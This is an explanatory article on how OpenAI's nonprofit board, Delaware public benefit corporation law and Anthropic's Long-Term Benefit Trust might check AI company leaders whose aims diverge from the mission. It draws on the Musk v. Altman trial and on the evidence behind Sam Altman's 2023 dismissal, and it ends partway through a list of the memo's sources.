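# Boards and benefit trusts as checks on AI company leaders whose values diverge from the mission

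## What are these boards and trusts, and what were they built to prevent?

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have placed a nonprofit board, a trust or a set of mission-bound directors above their executives. The two best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The founders of both companies expected AI to become powerful enough to affect everybody, including people who would never own a share or buy a product, so they gave some of the power over the company to people whose job is to protect a public purpose. In principle, those people can remove a chief executive whose aims conflict with human welfare. Whether they could do so in practice is much less clear, and depends partly on the rules about who appoints whom.

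### Who appoints and dismisses whom

In an ordinary company, the stockholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires everybody else, and can dismiss them. In 2023, Anthropic explained why it wanted a different structure, and listed the ways this one ties directors to stockholders. Stockholders can vote directors out or sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Members of the public have no comparable rights, even if they think the chief executive is dangerous. And if the chief executive holds most of the votes, they can choose the directors who are supposed to oversee them.

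A nonprofit has no owners above its board. Its directors answer for its mission, the public purpose written into its charter, and they commonly choose their own successors. OpenAI began this way. In November 2015, co-founder Sam Altman emailed fellow co-founder Elon Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails while Musk was suing it.

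A public benefit corporation (PBC) still has stockholders and can still make a profit, but under Delaware law its directors may balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, which is a PBC, has acknowledged that this form lets directors consider the public but gives the public no power over them. If a PBC's board dismissed a popular chief executive for the sake of the mission, stockholders who disliked the decision could still elect a different board.

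Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to elect some of its directors. Trustees normally hold property for the benefit of named people, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft it as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of shares with very little financial value and a great deal of voting power. Under the original design, its five trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

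The trustees elect directors but do not appoint the chief executive. If they want the chief executive dismissed, those directors must agree. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions, and it called the arrangement an experiment. It also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI now combines two of these forms. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes a PBC controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and values the Foundation's stake in the PBC at about $130 billion. The Foundation appoints and removes the PBC's directors, who oversee the chief executive.

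OpenAI's mission is "to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at or above the human level across most kinds of work. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A leader who wants to release models quickly and one who wants to wait could each plausibly cite either mission in support. That vagueness will make it hard for a board to show that its chief executive has abandoned the mission. It is harder to see how a leader who would be content for AI to replace humanity could cite them, since humanity is the intended beneficiary in both.

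### Google, Larry Page and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders were worried about particular people. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it might be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk later told a court that Google had the money, the computers and the talent at that time. According to evidence summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he and Altman agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies controlled by Google's Larry Page and Sergey Brin and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg.

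In April 2026 Musk testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He said he had once asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" By his account, Page answered that it would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

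This is Musk's account, and he gave it as a plaintiff who was asking for more than $150 billion. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, told the same jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Another guest's recollection partly supports Musk's account. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). But someone can think digital life desirable without thinking human extinction would be fine, and the testimony for that second remark is Musk's.

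Even if Musk has exaggerated the story, it illustrates the danger the founders had in mind. Page and Brin controlled their company, so if Page did hold such a view, the other stockholders could not have elected a board to dismiss him.

### The 2017 dispute over control

Two years later, the founders had the same worry about one another. Their research had convinced them that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they thought they could raise in donations. By the summer of 2017 all of them, including Musk, accepted that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would control it.

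Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own a majority of the shares, between 50 and 60 percent according to Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI. In an email that September he proposed to appoint four directors and give one seat each to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Under his plan, the board would soon grow to twelve members and perhaps sixteen. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes.

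A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman with second thoughts about the proposed structure. They told Musk that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they had concluded from the negotiation that it mattered a great deal to him. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They argued that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when they could build one that prevented this.

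Their argument does not depend on Musk having bad intentions. They thought that his intentions might change as the prize came closer, and they wanted a structure that would hold up if that happened. Musk had told them that their real protection was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual who walked out of it. (The events of 2023 complicate this a little, since the threat of departures turned out to be powerful. It worked in favour of the chief executive.)

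Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018. In court he said that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and that his co-founders had broken an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His 2017 email supports the point about dilution. But Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control later, and that when the others asked what would happen to it if he died, he said maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

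Under Musk's plan, adding or removing a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a colleague's removal, and Musk was to appoint four. His shareholding could have fallen a long way before anyone could remove his appointees.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the trial did not settle who was right about 2017. OpenAI still says that it was against the mission for any individual to have absolute control.

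In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments during the negotiation. They said they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. Sutskever had put these doubts about Altman in writing six years before he joined in dismissing him.

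That November, the others privately considered removing Musk from the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI, they thought his departure would help the mission but held back because pushing him out seemed morally wrong.

### Three kinds of divergence

Divergence here means a lasting gap between what a leader is trying to achieve and what the mission requires. A single bad decision does not count, nor does an honest disagreement about how to serve the mission. The gap can take at least three forms, and a board would need different evidence for each.

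A leader may put profit or power ahead of the mission. The co-founders feared this from Musk in 2017, and Musk later alleged it against Altman and Brockman. The leader need not hold unusual beliefs, and may care about the mission but keep finding that the company's growth, or their own position, has to come first. The signs are often documented in share allocations, voting rules and release schedules, although each tends to have a respectable business explanation.

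A leader may deceive the overseers. The board may not know the leader's aims, which could even be good, but the deception still damages its oversight, because directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them cannot reliably judge anything else about the company. Deception is also the easiest of the three problems to state as grounds for dismissal, since a board can compare what it was told with what happened.

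Or a leader may sincerely hold a succession view, the belief that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York for people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (Musk's AI company) attended, but attendance is weak evidence that someone holds this view, since one speaker was a former congressman who had come to disagree. Richard Sutton, who does not run an AI company but has won computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, has been more explicit. He said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would "be OK".

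Nobody seems to know how common the succession view is among people who run AI companies. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it "a niche position in the AI world" with influential adherents. In the essay, Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, says that the believers are few but hold positions of great influence, though this is one insider's impression and he did not name them. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) treats "pro-extinctionist" positions as one of three main families of philosophical thought about human extinction. The succession view is somewhat broader, because it includes people who would merely accept extinction.

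A leader of this sort could be scrupulously honest and indifferent to money but still disagree with the mission. They might also say nothing about the disagreement. Hiding a succession view from the board is also deception, but the board would have to discover the view before it could recognise the deception.

In the AI industry's one famous dismissal, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Former directors later testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Employees protested, and Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal. The former directors did not accuse him in that testimony of wanting AI to replace people, and no AI chief executive is known to have lost the job for holding that view. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a board acts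 against a powerful leader, but only indirect evidence of whether a board could recognise a leader who wants AI to replace people.

### The four steps

To stop a leader whose aims have diverged, a board or trust has to get through four steps:

1. Detect the divergence. The directors need information that does not come only from the person they are judging, and enough of it to tell a settled aim from a bad month.
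2. Decide to act. A majority has to agree that the evidence is good enough and that dismissal would serve the mission better than a warning or more waiting. OpenAI's founders stopped at this point with Musk in 2017.
3. Remove the leader. The directors need the legal power to do it and have to use that power correctly. Where a trust or a parent nonprofit sits above the board, it may first have to replace directors who refuse.
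4. Make the removal last. Employees, investors and business partners may all want the leader back, and some of them can do the company great damage if they do not get their way.

If any one of these steps fails, the leader stays in charge. OpenAI's directors completed the third step in November 2023 when they fired Sam Altman, but they failed at the fourth, and he returned as CEO within a week.

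## When may directors lawfully remove a leader who does not share the mission?

A board can remove most chief executives without cause, meaning it does not have to prove misconduct or give a reason. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a company's board manages the business or directs the people who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the bylaws or the board determine how long officers such as the chief executive serve.

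A company's bylaws can limit the directors' power to remove its chief executive. An employment contract may also promise a large payment on dismissal, though that makes the dismissal expensive rather than unlawful. American employment law forbids dismissing someone for certain reasons, such as religion. A leader who believes that AI should inherit the world might call that belief religious, so a careful board would want other grounds for dismissal as well.

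Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the whole board. On a board of seven, four directors could hold a valid meeting and three of them could dismiss the chief executive. They can meet by telephone. Acting without a meeting requires the written consent of every director, so a chief executive who is also a director could block the dismissal by refusing to sign.

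A dismissed chief executive keeps any seat on the board and might still vote at its next meeting. Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders remove directors, usually with or without cause. If the charter lets one class of shares elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause. The same rules apply to a nonprofit, with members in place of stockholders, unless its charter provides otherwise. A chief executive who holds most of the shares can remove the directors before being dismissed.

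Directors can generally dismiss a leader when no such owner can block it, but few people, if any, can force them to do so.

### Duties in a nonprofit

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that a nonprofit's directors must serve it with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. Care means, roughly, informing themselves before they decide. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own, which is difficult for a director who would gain from keeping the chief executive. Fidelity to the mission matters more in a nonprofit than in a business because a nonprofit has no owners to enrich.

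Schizer told the jury that a board oversees the officers and does not run the organisation itself. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important responsibilities. He said it is appropriate for the board to discharge a chief executive who it determines is not advancing the mission. By that standard, directors could discharge even an honest, hard-working chief executive who was leading the organisation towards a different goal.

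Calling a dismissal appropriate means only that the board may do it. Schizer came closer to saying that a board must act after Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because the safety of AI is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to withhold complete and reliable information from the board. His answers still leave open whether the board should respond with a warning or a dismissal.

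Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. He had never testified as an expert before, although he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. He testified about the customary practice of nonprofits, which is not quite the same as the law. His opinions also relied on facts that Molo still had to prove, and the jury never decided whether Molo had. But his account of the basic duties is conventional, and OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, mostly attacked other points.

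Jackson suggested that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the commercial company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had fulfilled its responsibility.

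One of Schizer's complaints was that the nonprofit had given up value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and its 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. Jackson had a reasonable point against this, since a charity with $200 billion is not obviously a victim. But the size of the stake would not help if the chief executive were pursuing the wrong aim, and a charity whose leader opposes its purpose is more dangerous if it is rich.

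The law is also lenient towards directors who fail to notice such a leader. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on information from the company's officers, so a board will seldom be liable for believing a chief executive who deceived it. This seems fair, since part-time directors have to trust somebody, and the rule would not protect directors who had already stopped trusting the chief executive and kept quiet. But the law puts little pressure on a contented board to look for problems.

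### Duties in a public benefit corporation

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require a PBC's directors to balance its mission against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company materially affects. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what PBC status changes. In his view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which carried his example, noted that a PBC's directors might have had to consider more than the price. By the same reasoning, PBC directors can dismiss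 a chief executive whom investors strongly support, even if they expect the company to lose a lot of money as a result.

They can also keep that chief executive. When directors make a decision that involves the balance, section 365 treats them as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed and disinterested (meaning that they have no personal stake in the outcome) and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is very easy to pass. For example, one board might learn that its chief executive would be content for AI to replace people, dismiss the leader, and accept the loss of several billion dollars. Another board might consider the same evidence, decide that its chief executive is still the most likely person to keep the company ahead of more reckless rivals, and retain the leader. A Delaware court would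 probably uphold both decisions if the directors were informed and disinterested.

Directors can qualify as disinterested more easily than the term suggests. Owning shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects, unless it would create a conflict in an ordinary company. Directors whose wealth depends on the company's growth may therefore be able to vote on whether to dismiss the leader responsible for that growth.

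The directors also run little risk of having to pay damages personally. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the company's charter says it does.

Anthropic's directors also owe members of the public no duty on account of the company's stated public benefit, so people cannot enforce its promise to humanity merely because they are among its intended beneficiaries.

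The law requires a PBC's board to tell its stockholders, at least every two years, what objectives it has set for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well the company has done. But the board chooses its own objectives and measures, and it need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's own rules require this. A chief executive's aims could change completely without the statement showing it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A board would face that test if serving the public benefit meant dismissing a successful chief executive.

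### A leader who thinks AI successors would benefit humanity

The directors' decision is harder when a leader claims to be fulfilling the mission than when the leader plainly rejects it. Suppose a chief executive argues that AI systems, which have learned from almost everything people have written, are humanity's children and will carry human values to places people could never reach. In this executive's view, handing the world over to them is the best thing that could happen to humanity. The directors would have to decide whether the executive has abandoned "the benefit of humanity" or merely holds an unusual theory of how to achieve it.

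A plan to replace human beings breaches the mission on its ordinary reading, because "humanity" means human beings, and they cannot benefit from a future they are not in. OpenAI's mission refers to "all of humanity", which is difficult to reconcile with a plan that leaves no humans. Anthropic's refers to humanity's "long-term benefit", which seems to assume that humans will still exist in the long term to receive it. The directors of a PBC must also weigh the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and replacing people would materially affect them. The directors would have to consider those people even if a court read "humanity" very broadly.

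The leader could reply that "humanity" often means a civilisation or a line of descent. When people talk about benefiting humanity over a thousand years, they accept that everyone alive today will have died and that their descendants may be very different. If those descendants still count as humanity, the leader might say, it is arbitrary to exclude heirs made of silicon. This reply is more persuasive if people choose the change gradually and nobody dies early because of it. It is a much weaker defence of the remark about AI wiping out all humans that Musk attributed to Larry Page.

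Delaware law alone would not settle the matter. Section 362 of the Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect on "persons, entities, communities or interests" other than stockholders in that role, including environmental and scientific effects. "Entities" ordinarily means organisations, but the definition does not limit public benefits to human beings, so someone could perhaps charter a PBC for the good of AI systems. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic instead chose the word "humanity", which counts against the leader. If Musk's account is right, at least one OpenAI founder wanted the company to exist because the alternative appalled him.

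The first reading is much stronger, since courts usually begin with the ordinary meaning of a charter's words. But no court is known to have decided the question, and neither company's mission sentence defines "humanity". Until a court rules, the directors can apply whatever meaning a majority of them accept. A board with enough sympathisers could keep such a leader and sincerely believe it was being faithful to the mission.

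What a leader believes is also different from what they do, and a mission governs the organisation's conduct. Someone could privately think that human extinction would be no great loss and still run the company exactly as its mission requires, much as a lawyer can properly defend a client they dislike. Schizer's standard was whether the chief executive is advancing the mission, and a private opinion does not obviously fail it. Shutting down research on keeping AI under human control might fail it, as might releasing a dangerous model without a review or telling the directors that a review was unnecessary.

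When a chief executive skips a safety review, the directors can object without establishing the motive. This makes the board's job easier, because the chief executive may have acted out of greed, haste or a belief that AI should replace humans.

Directors considering dismissal do not have to wait for a breach. They are also predicting how the leader will behave when the stakes are high and there is no time to consult the board. If the leader would not mind the outcome the mission exists to prevent, the directors have a good reason to want someone else, and removal without cause lets them act on it. The danger is that they would start punishing people for speculating, since philosophers often discuss human extinction without wanting it. A fair board would want to hear the view from the leader directly or see it in a series of decisions.

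A board that looked only at conduct could act too late, because a patient leader could behave impeccably for years and then make one irreversible decision.

### Who can sue when directors do nothing

If the directors know that their chief executive opposes the mission and do nothing, very few people can sue them. For a nonprofit, the most important is the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf and can sue without being a donor or owner. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states oversee it, and in 2025 both attached conditions to its restructuring. Their charity cases usually concern missing money or insiders who enrich themselves. A case about a chief executive's opinions on humanity's future would be unfamiliar to them, and they might reasonably hesitate to tell a board whom to employ.

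A director who loses the vote can demand another meeting, resign or go to the press. Whether they can also sue depends on the state. In California, even a lone director can threaten to sue, because the state's nonprofit law lets directors, among others, bring a case over a breach of charitable trust (the misuse of property held for a charitable purpose).

The rules for a PBC are narrower. Under section 367, plaintiffs may sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth when that is less. Because the wording covers any type of action, a literal reading excludes a director who owns no shares, and perhaps an attorney general. An attorney general could still reach OpenAI through the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. That route is not available for Anthropic,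 which has no nonprofit parent.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company like that lists its shares, a $2 million stake is enough to sue. Going public brings new pressure for profit, but it also means that a few wealthy critics or a well-funded campaign group could afford to bring a case about the mission. They would have to buy their shares in advance, because anyone who sues on a company's behalf in Delaware must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging.

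Stockholders who sued the directors for keeping such a leader would probably lose. To get past section 365, they would need to show that the directors were uninformed, had a personal conflict or made a decision no sensible person would approve. Their best case might be against a board that had never discussed the problem, since the section protects only informed decisions. Even then, a court could order the directors to consider the public benefit properly without ordering a dismissal. For most large stockholders, winning would also damage their own investment.

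### Musk v. Altman

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million and no longer sat on its board, so he sued mainly as an aggrieved donor. He filed the federal case in August 2024. He later asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their roles, award money and return OpenAI to nonprofit status, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

Musk's case was difficult because donors do not usually keep control of their gifts. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared him to a parent who has no say in whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor could not stop a nonprofit from converting. Musk therefore had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, with conditions that OpenAI's leaders were bound to respect.

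In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued, because she considered the question of whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up" (quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She also mentioned evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she thought an unlawful conversion could do enough public harm to justify an early trial on that claim. She expected that the case as a whole would not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

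That October OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide the main claims without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to bring the charitable-trust claim and that no such trust existed. She refused. Musk eventually dropped most of his case, and only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint reached the jury: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had profited at the charity's expense. The jury also considered whether Microsoft had assisted the breach. Musk sought as much as $134 billion, or $150 billion in some accounts, for OpenAI's charitable arm.

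The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Jurors heard former directors explain why they had dismissed Altman, and Molo argued that the dismissal called Altman's integrity and commitment to the mission into question. Jurors heard much less about whether AI might destroy humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Gonzalez Rogers had made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The dispute was about money, promises and corporate structure, so even a complete victory for Musk would have had little bearing on leaders with a succession view.

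On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, so his August 2024 suit could cover only claims that arose since August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had missed the deadline because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. The judge had twice left this dispute for the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so she could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

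The jurors found the charitable-trust claim too late. According to Exlitem, the verdict form then had them skip the questions about who was at fault, so nobody decided those questions. Otherwise the jurors would have had to decide whether the founders' early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and then whether Altman and Brockman had violated it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the business (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

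William Savitt, for OpenAI, called the result a substantive decision and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer, Molo, correctly said the jury had made no finding on the breach itself. It rejected Musk's account of when his claims arose, but it did not find that OpenAI had kept to its mission.

A three-year limit on filing suit makes it harder to use the courts against a gradual divergence. If a company moves away from its mission in small steps, a plaintiff has very little evidence after the first step and may be too late to sue by the time the pattern is obvious. Directors face no such limit and can dismiss a chief executive today because of something that began seven years ago. They can also do it in an afternoon, whereas Musk waited 21 months for a verdict on whether he had sued in time.

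On May 19 Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, and even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial on the charitable-trust question.

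## What did OpenAI's directors know before they fired Sam Altman?

On November 16, 2023, the day before the dismissal, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The three directors from outside it were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on technology policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

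The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from a day of sworn questioning in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, is the best public source on what Sutskever told the other directors. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but did not think it feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with the chief executive. After the three departures, he and the outside directors had four of the six votes. The timing of the dismissal therefore depended partly on when they had a majority, and some of the evidence was already a year old.

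### What the outside directors saw for themselves

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, but she took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the launch. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). A jury might discount her word because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner and McCauley, who have no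 such ties, also said the board was not told.

"The board" here must mean the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew what OpenAI was about to release. Not telling the outside directors about ChatGPT also looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI launched it as a research preview, and a chief executive who expected a minor release might not have thought to tell part-time directors, so the complaint could be true without anyone having lied.

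Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, even while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The directors learned of it anyway, apparently during 2023. Altman's explanation was that the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons, according to the blogger thezvi's summary, in *OpenAI #12*, of an investigation by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. That may well explain why the fund was in his name, but not why the directors did not hear about it from him. At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

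The directors also had reason to doubt what Altman told them about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. Hagey reports that Altman told the directors this safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner checked and found it had approved only one. Microsoft also began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. Both episodes seem to date from the months around GPT-4's release, well before the dismissal. Altman has responded to the charge that he lied to the old board, which would cover the GPT-4 approvals, by saying there was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

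The last of these incidents began in October 2023, weeks before the dismissal, when Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over the article. McCauley had not said that, according to thezvi, who thinks the false claim alone was enough to justify firing Altman. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified about the incident under oath.

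Altman's objection to the article could have been honest. Sutskever called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and said he had himself at one point supported asking Toner to go. But a false report of a colleague's opinion is different from an objection, and this one could have changed who sat on the board that oversaw Altman. Sutskever and McCauley could check it simply by comparing what they had heard.

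### What the executives told them

Much of the remaining evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who brought the directors a series of complaints about Altman's management. Brockman reported to her, but in Hagey's account he went directly to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. After Murati complained to Altman, Altman began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and he stopped only when she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, it was more serious than ordinary bad management, because the outside directors depended on executives like Murati to tell them what was going on.

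Sutskever's own complaint was that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Hagey, Altman had promised each of them the job of directing the company's research, and the company lost months of work as a result. Sutskever regarded this as lying. A less hostile observer might call it a manager's habit of telling people what they want to hear, but that is hard to distinguish from lying if the manager knows he can't keep both promises.

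The most important of Murati's allegations concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. She said Altman had told her that the legal department, under Jason Kwon, did not think the model needed to go to the joint safety board. When a lawyer asked her under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She testified that she had confirmed that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and she called the difference a "misalignment" (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*).

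This is good evidence, because Murati heard Altman's statement herself and then checked it with Kwon. Altman and Kwon may still have misunderstood each other about what the lawyers had advised. The evidence also does not show that OpenAI released the model without a review. When Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. Molo's question to Schizer about an unreviewed release therefore rested on a premise that Sutskever could not confirm.

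### The 52-page memo

Sutskever talked to the outside directors before he wrote anything down. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked if he had screenshots. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which the lawyers in Musk's case labelled Exhibit 19. Its first page said that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman.

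He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using email that disappears after it is read. He was afraid that it would leak, and that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". His secrecy was understandable if he was right about Altman, but it meant that the three directors judged the allegations without anyone putting them to Altman, the person best able to rebut them.

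Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever could not remember which, but when Eddy went through the memo with him, he traced one item after another back to her:

- The screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo and Kwon's opinion.
- A claim that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.
- Text messages between Altman and Brockman.
- Murati's written review of Altman.
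- A claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.
- A claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman.

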